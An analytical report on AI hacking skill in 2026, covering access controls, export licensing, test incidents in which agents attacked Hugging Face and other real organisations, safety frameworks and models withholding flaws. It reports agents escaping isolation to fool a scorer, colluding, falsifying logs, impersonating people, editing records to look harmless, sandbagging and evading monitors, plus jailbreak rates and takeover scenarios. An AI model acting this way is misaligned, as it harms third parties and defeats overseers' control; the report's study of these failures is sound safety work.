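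The weakness of both methods is that attackers and defenders often make the same requests. In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion, which turned out to come from OpenAI's models during a test. The investigators tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands. The providers blocked the requests because their safeguards, as Hugging Face put it, "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The investigators then reconstructed the attack with help from GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines.

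Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, considers this incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security. Fable 5 would not even proofread Willison's article about the incident and passed it to a less capable model. Willison thinks limits meant to make people safer may be making them less safe.

Even a good safeguard can mostly affect defenders if they send most of the requests. Suppose a model receives 1,000 security requests, 990 from defenders and 10 from attackers. A safeguard that stops 90% of the attackers' requests and wrongly stops 10% of the defenders' will block 9 requests from attackers and 99 from defenders. If the developer relaxes it until it stops half of the attackers' requests and 2% of the defenders', it will block 5 from attackers and about 20 from defenders. Which setting is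 better depends on how much harm one attacker can do and how easily a blocked defender can find another tool.

Safeguards can also miss real attackers. Uren describes an unskilled hacker who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren takes the case as evidence that nobody can separate legitimate security work from crime without knowing what the user intends.

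Newer safeguards appear to be stronger. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple ways of getting past safeguards worked on GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks and never on the safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their finding fits what others have seen of Chinese models. The government testers reported that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's limits (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). An attacker who finds Claude too strict can therefore switch to one of those models. Defenders can switch too, but Hugging Face lost time when it did so in the middle of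 an attack.

### Vetting the users

If a request doesn't reveal its sender's intent, a developer can find out who the sender is. Anthropic and OpenAI both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. OpenAI calls its approach "controlled acceleration" and argues for giving more defenders access, with safeguards that vary by user. Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In June OpenAI loosened the limits on its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which by then scored higher than Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

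Vetting suits a security team that plans ahead. It is less useful to an organisation that only learns it needs such a model during a break-in, because it has to wait for approval while the intruder is still inside.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, objects to the whole system of tiered access. Large, well-known companies got into Glasswing first, and some of them were also in OpenAI's early group. R Street argues that attackers already have open models of comparable skill, so tiers mainly keep the tools from smaller defenders. It would let everybody buy the best models. It points out that a bank has an advantage over an attacker with the same model, because the bank can scan its own source code and repair flaws permanently.

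This defensive argument is more persuasive for a bank with engineers than for its smaller customers. R Street's evidence for parity also relies on AISLE's test, which was easier than a real search. In June, attackers' models were still well behind at writing exploits. If the developers had sold Mythos 5 to everyone that month, attackers would have gained about five months on the hardest part of their work.

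Z.ai tried a much shorter version of the same policy, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary hold with the standing registration at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that small teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed companies shouldn't control them. The company also published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had identified in 269 open-source projects. Two weeks is enough to begin reporting that many flaws, but maintainers who already had long queues could hardly have fixed them in that time.

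### The US government restricts releases

In June 2026, the US government made some of these decisions itself when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, explain that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American users, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, which described the outcome as a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

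The reported reason was that the models could find critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. There is a reasonable case for letting a government intervene, because a company that delays a release alone loses customers to rivals that don't, and intelligence agencies may know more than the company about who is waiting to misuse the model.

The June order was a crude way to preserve defenders' head start. It shut out defenders along with attackers, and it treated Fable and Mythos alike, although Fable was more likely to refuse to turn a flaw into a working exploit. Willison suspects officials didn't understand this difference. The order also couldn't bind foreign developers. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights soon afterwards.

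Woodward and Rogoyski are mainly concerned with countries that have no leading AI company. If such a country relies on American models for its cyber defence, the US government can remove part of that defence within days. They see this as a future danger, because most intruders still exploit basic security failings. Few countries could afford to train a competitive model. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access, sharing resources with neighbours, running models on domestic computers and keeping open-weight models in reserve.

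That reserve is more capable than many people assume, but more exposed to politics, since most of the best open-weight models come from China. A British hospital group that has downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. But if Chinese companies stop publishing new weights, its copy will find a shrinking share of the flaws that the newest closed models can exploit.

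## What the hacking incidents during AI testing in 2026 show

Access rules decide who may use a model's hacking skill. OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AISI would all pass any vetting, but in the summer of 2026 they disclosed that models they were testing had attacked outsiders without anyone asking them to.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models write exploits. In this benchmark, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol and other models, including an unreleased one that it calls highly persistent. It intended each agent to work alone and offline, but many contacted one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

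OpenAI dates the height of the compromise to 11 to 13 July, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion at the time. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly a day later.

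*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. The three researchers, working for METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

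Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports had said that the agents wanted the answers to the test. Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the vulnerability in question can't yield the flag, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for a way to cheat. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

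### Anthropic's search of its records

The news led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs. Across six of them, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The security company Irregular had built the test environments. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

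In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's system and stopped when it recognised that its target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic reached before publication had not noticed the intrusions.

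In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That brought the total to seven runs. In its September reassessment, Anthropic said a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious.

### The British tests

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of these runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. (IST gives 17 actions in total and 15 for Mythos 5, but AISI's own report has the higher numbers.) Most of the actions were part of a single agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped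 all the runs within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic, and found no evidence of real-world harm.

The three organisations were testing under different conditions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, until the agents got through | Open by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
| Filters against misuse | Reduced | Off | Off |
| Instructions | Exact prompt unpublished | No internet; no limits on where to look for the flag | Nothing against using the internet or deceiving people |
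| Time before discovery | About a week | Months, in the earliest cases | Three days at most |

### Were the tests at fault?

Several security executives blamed the people who had built the test environments. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* quotes one of them, Aviv Nahum, who saw "preventable security mistakes" and no "autonomous rebellion". Anthropic took a similar view at first, saying in July that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. The harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test.

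There are good reasons to think the tests were at fault. In a capture-the-flag exercise, models are told to break into something, and Anthropic's prompts didn't limit what the models could attack. OpenAI's models made the same mistake as Opus 4.7. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that they also broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company, during a test at Irregular where internet access was open by mistake. A fault in the tests would naturally explain why two companies' models went wrong in the same way.

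Some of Anthropic's later experiments also support it. When researchers replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model's original target had gone offline halfway through its run. Researchers replayed that run with a new instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed, and it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that the target was offline. So a clear scope and permission to stop might have prevented at least some of the harm.

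Anthropic found that the filters on its public model, Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Testers switch such filters off to measure what a model can do. Vetted security teams also work with fewer safeguards than ordinary customers, so they have less protection against such incidents.

### Going past a recognised limit

Bad test design explains how the agents could reach real victims, but it explains much less well why OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in because it would help the shared effort to cheat. Their decision did not depend on mistaking a real company for a simulated one. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

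The agents were misaligned but had no hidden plan. They were trying to get a passing score for themselves and for the group. They also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The faked entries they noticed were small trials. Whenever the agents gave a reason for altering the records, it was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, though the changes could also have misled a person reading the records.

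In September, Anthropic retracted its first interpretation of its own incidents because it had relied too much on the models' written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 kept calling the internet a simulation. To check this, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly judged the systems to be real for only about 1% of its actions.

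The researchers then replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of them, about as often as before. It reliably dropped the plan only when the test output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. When asked whether it might be causing harm, it said so 27% of the time if the question came as a private note that no operator would read, and 13% of the time otherwise.

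Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 showed biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic is assessing its own product, but this conclusion is easier to believe than its first one because it is less flattering. The experiments have weaknesses. Some of the misbehaviour in the replays may simply continue what the model had done earlier in the transcript, and the researchers relied heavily on other AI models for the scoring.

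The results also suggest a limit to how much a better prompt could have helped. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in 40% when the model took three more turns after reading it. A sentence at the top of the prompt might have had little effect by the end of a run of nearly 1,900 actions.

The most encouraging episode was the research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic described in July as a hopeful sign. It now looks less encouraging, because when researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The model might still have stopped later, but it is not known when.

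The British case is harder to classify. AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude it couldn't solve the exercise by permitted means, but some agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. When someone challenged the malicious code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The agent was deceiving people, but still in order to finish the exercise.

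In October, AISI (2026) followed up with a study of the alignment failures behind the incident, alongside its work on safer test environments. It treats the two as separate problems because a test environment should prevent harm even if the model misbehaves. This seems right, and the competing explanations of the incident conflict only if one of them has to account for all of it.

### What skill added and what aims added

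Some of the incidents depended on hacking skill much more than others. OpenAI's agents had to get out of an isolated environment and then into a company that uses AI in its own defence, and a weak hacker would probably have managed neither. The Claude models found the connection already open and used basic techniques, and Anthropic says they neither found nor exploited any complex vulnerability. In the British AISI case, the agent's main strategy was social rather than technical, according to The Record. Better skill at finding flaws would have changed little in the Anthropic and AISI incidents, and weaker but equally determined hackers could have caused them too.

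A model can need persistence as well as skill to get past restrictions. In a separate case described by OpenAI, a model was working on an ordinary programming task. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal chat, but the task's own instructions said to post them publicly. The model followed the task's instructions and spent an hour finding a way past restrictions on outside access. Earlier models met the same obstacle, found no vulnerability and gave up on that part. OpenAI calls them "less persistent", but they may also have been worse at finding flaws, and this one case isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

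Anthropic's simulations come closer to separating skill from willingness. In one, the agent got a capture-the-flag task that it couldn't solve by permitted means, and researchers recorded whether it did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. In another, agents got programming tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or crossing the boundary of the test environment.

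| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking task | Attempt to cross the boundary in programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's tests, but it did far less harm in both simulations. Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary more often than any other model, including much stronger ones, so willingness to cross it doesn't simply rise with hacking skill. The absolute rates are less reliable than these comparisons, because another AI was trying to tempt the models into misbehaving and because some models correctly said their surroundings were fake.

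A third simulation copied parts of the Hugging Face attack but made the hacking easy, so that it tested willingness to attack rather than skill. None of the eight models in the table attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to cheat for reward attacked in 38% of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 presumably could have attacked too, so the difference came from what training had taught the model to pursue.

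Anthropic passed up a chance to make Mythos 5 more cautious. It trained two versions, one of them partly on tasks that had become impossible, which rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic released it, a decision it now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

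The agents in the Hugging Face attack also cooperated, which a test of a single model would miss. They shared what they had learned, handed out work and warned new agents about mistakes. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the result would help the others. Wijk and colleagues doubt that one agent of similar ability could have got as far, even with much more time.

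### From incident to takeover

IST rates the incidents at Level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control risk, which runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where the means of controlling AI have fundamentally broken down. Incidents reach Level 2 when they spread from test environments to real systems and several of them show the same warning sign, in this case agents acquiring resources without authorisation. IST found the British case the most worrying because the agent manipulated people as well as showing technical skill.

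The rating is useful for showing that something has moved beyond the laboratory, but it is coarse, because it groups agents that broke through isolation with agents whose testers had given them internet access. IST also published it on 6 August, three weeks before the full extent of the co-operation among OpenAI's agents became public.

Redwood Research goes much further, arguing that, as things stand, the same kind of misalignment that led AI systems to attack Hugging Face will set off *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. On this argument, the danger could arise even if no AI had been plotting from the start.

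People who worry about loss of control describe a scenario in which agents start a rogue deployment inside an AI company and interfere with the systems that should detect it. The company keeps buying chips and training better models, which strengthens the hidden group. As the company hands more of its research to AI, the group gains control over future AI development, and by then governments may depend on the same systems. OpenAI's agents did nothing of this kind, but they did co-operate in large numbers, make sacrifices for their group and falsify records. A future group could do the same things to deceive its overseers.

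A reader of Redwood Research's post objected that the public evidence showed extreme pursuit of a goal during one hacking test, with safeguards deliberately reduced, but not an aim that lasts from one situation to the next or a drive for power. The reader added that even the idea that the agents were seeking a score was an inference from their behaviour. The reader called the path from this behaviour to takeover "a coherent threat model" but said the incident hadn't established it.

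The objection holds, although the METR and Redwood investigation weakens parts of it. The researchers could read the agents' reasoning, so the evidence for the motive is no longer only behavioural. The project also outlasted some of the agents working on it, because new agents read the old messages and continued the work. In the British tests, later agents also picked up accounts that an earlier one had left behind. An aim can apparently persist in a group even if each agent has it only for the length of a task. But the agents pursued the same narrow aim throughout. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

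The same reader thought the more immediate danger was an ordinary one, much like the booking company's overnight agent breaking through a boundary to finish a legitimate job. The clinics' patients could be worse off even if no takeover followed.

### Investigations and the European Commission

In response to the disclosures, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and to provide $100 million of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In September Anthropic agreed to give METR at least eight weeks of access to its transcripts and staff. OpenAI has tightened its monitoring of what its agents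 write and do, and AISI now requires a positive reason before allowing internet access in a test.

The European Commission could fine OpenAI and Anthropic up to 3% of their yearly sales under the EU's AI Act. It sent both companies requests for information in October and was still assessing their replies in early December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January.

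The Act exempts research, however, and the incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research, but legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers internal research. If it doesn't, the Act does little to regulate the stage at which developers run their newest models with the fewest safeguards.

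## How the three verdicts combine when the skill is classified

The kind of risk a safety rule addresses largely determines whether it covers a company's internal tests. A rule against misuse mainly concerns releasing a model to outsiders, whereas a rule against misaligned models also has to cover the months when only the developer is using the model. AI skill at finding vulnerabilities belongs in both risk categories, and it also has a defensive benefit that neither category includes.

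AI companies decide how to classify the skill in their safety frameworks, which set out the abilities the companies consider dangerous and what they will do once a model has them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary.

### Where the frameworks put hacking skill

OpenAI sets out its own rules in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In August 2026, it announced plans to revise them in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but it was still applying them in September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian law and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April and Anthropic's *Responsible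 Scaling Policy* (2026) from July. For China, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* how Shanghai AI Laboratory applied that framework to 13 models.

| Framework | Attacks that people want | A model acting against its operators | Defensive benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own rules | Cybersecurity | Also cybersecurity, plus categories still under research | Better defences are among the listed safeguards |
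| Google | Misuse | Separate misalignment category | Lowers the recommended protection for model weights |
| Anthropic | Thresholds include chemical and biological weapons | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Company weighs all benefits against risks |
| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Not part of the test for accepting a risk |
| Liu and colleagues | Cyber offence, split into uplift and autonomy | Deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research | Automated repair is a mitigation |

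OpenAI's rules cover misuse and loss of control under one heading. A model reaches the *High* level in cybersecurity if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real attacks. OpenAI is concerned that such a model might upset the balance between attack and defence by multiplying the number of attacks. It is also concerned that a model that could work for long periods without direction might get past the company's restrictions and monitoring, and that OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk. At the High level, OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misuse before release and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. For biological and chemical weapons at the same level, it requires only safeguards against misuse and security for the model.

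Google treats hacking as a form of misuse, and requires safeguards against misuse only before it releases a model outside the company. Its misalignment rules cover internal use, and apply once a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. A Google model could therefore be an excellent hacker without that skill triggering any extra safeguards inside the company. Hacking skill and the ability to get around oversight probably overlap, since being good at breaking software helps a model get around oversight. But a test of exploit writing doesn't measure whether a model can tell that somebody is watching it.

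Anthropic's thresholds include two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI and one for automated research, and none of these four depends on cyber skill. In the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that cyber operations "require significant investigation", according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on that version. Anthropic still restricted access to Mythos Preview, so a company's thresholds don't determine all of its decisions. Its threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately good at working alone and at subterfuge. This fits the argument that an AI inside a laboratory may not need to hack anything.

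### Automation is not misalignment

Liu and colleagues distinguish *uplift*, in which AI helps a person attack, from *autonomy*, in which AI carries out the whole attack. They measure uplift with capture-the-flag exercises and autonomy with 32 simulated environments. They credit the distinction to Google documents from 2025, although Google's 2026 framework has only one cyber level, called uplift.

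Autonomy in this sense still means carrying out an attack that somebody wants. The fully automated campaign that Google found in November would count as autonomous, but the AI did what its users wanted. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any user wanting them to. A framework that separates uplift from autonomy therefore distinguishes two kinds of misuse, but still needs a category for attacks that nobody asked for. The Chinese framework has several such categories, including deception, self-replication and collusion between agents.

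The distinction also affects when a safeguard starts to apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's 2025 revision, objects that a model must automate attacks to reach the High level. AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates any attacks, in which case the danger would arrive before the safeguards.

The same skill counts twice under the EU categories, once as cyber offence and once as loss of control. OpenAI has three tiers for each. A model in the middle loss-of-control tier might plant hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review, or exploit gaps in the systems that monitor it. Both take much the same knowledge as finding flaws in a browser. Counting the skill twice seems right because each category calls for different safeguards, but OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

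The frameworks also set different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's rules define severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal framework uses a lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A thousand ransomware attacks that each cost a clinic $100,000 would not meet either threshold, although cheap AI agents make this kind of harm the most likely.

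### How the benefits count

Google is the most specific in crediting defence. It recommends moderately strong protection for the weights of a model that greatly helps attackers, and says that stronger protection probably isn't worth its cost because society could respond to a theft with automated defence. This reasoning is stronger for software whose owners repair it quickly than for organisations that install patches months late. The first half-year of Project Glasswing also did not show that attackers were exploiting fewer flaws.

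When assessing misuse, Google also considers what other public models can do. If a competitor's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's own model adds little risk of misuse. Google's list of factors for misalignment covers how the model itself tends to behave and doesn't include other models. This difference makes sense because a criminal who can already download a good hacking model gains little from a second one, but the existence of that model doesn't make an agent inside Google any safer.

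Anthropic counts benefits more broadly. Its regular Risk Reports must explain whether it believes the benefits to the world justify the risks of training and releasing its models. Defensive benefits can therefore count in the judgement, but the company is estimating the benefits of a product it sells, and nobody has a reliable measure of attacks prevented. Anthropic plans to have outside reviewers examine the reports.

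In OpenAI's rules, defensive uses don't raise the threshold for dangerous skill. After a model crosses the threshold, the company should help improve cyber defence, among other things. This keeps measuring the danger separate from deciding whether to accept it, which makes it harder to present one as the other.

### Astra, the first model rated Critical

OpenAI's highest level, *Critical*, covers a model that can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, a model it was developing. It confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September and released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

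Under the rules, OpenAI should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, it paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back its largest training run until 28 August, but continued smaller runs under stricter controls. The rule is less strict than it sounds, because OpenAI itself decides when its safeguards are adequate.

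OpenAI tested separately for help given to malicious users and for unauthorised actions by the model. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, researchers gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI built that test after the Hugging Face attack and had concentrated on the same fault when training Astra, so the result is better evidence about that fault than about others.

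Misuse filters already hindered defenders. The misalignment monitor hinders them further because it can pause the long-running agents they use to search large programs. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring its internal training and tests used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models did.

OpenAI has since begun to arrange its safeguards by stage. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes isolating models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely during internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Rules arranged this way can cover hacking skill before release even if no one has settled whether it is a misuse or misalignment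 problem.

### Four cases

The effect of the skill depends on whether defenders or attackers have the advantage, and on whether the model does what its developers intend. The table gives only two options for each, although both are matters of degree.

| | Balance favours defence | Balance favours attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Model aligned** | Risk falls wherever owners repair software and users update it | Human misuse is the main danger |
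| **Model misaligned** | Outside software resists the model, but it keeps the access it has inside its developer | People and the model can both exploit weak software |

Mozilla expects a future in which the model is aligned and defence is ahead. Owners find most flaws before attackers do, the model reports what it finds, and updates reach users quickly. But the balance differs from one program to another, and attackers could still be ahead on the clinics' booking software.

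**Aligned model, attack ahead.** In this case, alignment helps only when the attacker uses a model whose developer trained it to refuse. Even then, an attacker who keeps trying can succeed. If each attempt to trick Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can ban an account that keeps trying. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses only modest concern about misuse of models that stay on the developer's servers, because small attacks would probably come to light before large ones and the developer could then withdraw the model. This reasoning doesn't apply to open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw them.

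If a model is misaligned but defenders are ahead of attackers, well-repaired software limits the model much as it limits a criminal. An escaped copy would find fewer servers to break into and fewer accounts to steal. The repairs do much less to limit a model that is still on its developer's systems, because it may already have the access it needs.

Suppose an outside criminal has ten ways to do serious damage to an AI laboratory, five through software flaws and five through stolen passwords or deceived employees. A misaligned agent working there also has ten, but only one depends on a flaw, and the other nine use permissions the laboratory gave it. Fixing 95% of the flaws removes almost half of the criminal's options but only about a tenth of the agent's. The laboratory also has to reduce the agent's permissions, as OpenAI began to do after the Hugging Face attack. Fixing flaws then removes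 a larger share of the agent's remaining options.

A model that repairs software well lowers the risk from criminals, but its success can also increase the damage it could do itself. Its developer comes to trust it more and gives it more code to work on, more permissions and less supervision. Those are the conditions in Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI.

If the model is misaligned and the skill helps attackers more than defenders, the dangers add up, and each can make the other worse. A model that escaped its developer would find many weak systems to run on, and investigators already dealing with thousands of AI agents run by criminals might not notice one more. The model might also get out through theft. Google warns that people who steal a highly capable model may run it without adequate control and oversight, so a thief who wanted a hacking tool could accidentally release a misaligned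 system.

A better balance between attack and defence helps in both rows of the table, but it helps less when the model is misaligned. A developer also can't tell from that balance whether the model is misaligned. A fall in successful attacks would show that defenders were gaining on human attackers, but it would be little evidence of how a model would behave if it had not yet had a reason to misbehave.

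### When the model withholds flaws

All of this assumes that defenders' tools report what they find. That assumption will matter more as people rely more on AI for security. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models.

The earlier formula for the number of flaws an attacker can use was N × a × (1 − d), where d is the share that defenders find and fix. If the defenders' model withholds a share w of the flaws it finds, the fixed share falls to d × (1 − w), and the attacker can expect to use

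N × a × (1 − d × (1 − w))

The earlier illustrative values were 1,000 flaws, an attacker who finds 20% of them and defenders who find 95%. An honest model finds and reports 950 flaws, which leaves 50 open, and the attacker finds 10 of those. A model that withholds a tenth of the 950 it finds reports only 855, which leaves 145 open, and the attacker finds 29.

| Share withheld (w) | Flaws fixed | Known to the model but unreported | Usable by an outside attacker |
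|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 0 | 10 |
| 1% | about 940 | about 10 | about 12 |
| 10% | 855 | 95 | 29 |
| 50% | 475 | 475 | 105 |

The 95 unreported flaws matter more than the extra 19 that outsiders can use, because the model has already found them, while an outsider still has to search for an open flaw. If the search covered the laboratory's own software, some of the 95 could be in the programs that restrict the model. A selective model could withhold only 1% and keep the ten most useful flaws.

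Withholding also does more damage as defence improves. In the earlier example with middling tools, defenders fixed 60% of the flaws and the attacker could use 40. Withholding a tenth raises that number to 46, an increase of 15%. With the very good tools, withholding a tenth nearly triples the number of usable flaws, because so few would otherwise have remained. This estimate may be too low, because an attacker with a similar model might find 60% of the withheld flaws instead of 20%, which would make 57 of the 95 usable.

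Flaws can go unreported even when a model has no hidden plan. It may stop early because its training rewarded it for finishing, or a safeguard may block it from describing a dangerous flaw. It may also come across a flaw while doing something else. When OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recent flaws in a browser component, the model discovered two further zero-days and used them in an attack. The task was to exploit known flaws, so a report limited to those could have left out the new ones. OpenAI did learn of them and began reporting them to the maintainers.

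### Do models withhold what they know?

Testing directly whether a model reports every flaw it finds would require comparing what it found with what it reported. The quality of its reports doesn't show whether it left any out. People confirmed about nine in ten of the serious flaws they checked from Mythos Preview's search of open-source software, but that figure measures false alarms. It would be the same if the model had left out a random tenth of the flaws it found.

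The closest evidence is about *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag undetected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. Astra could also sometimes get past internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, and it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

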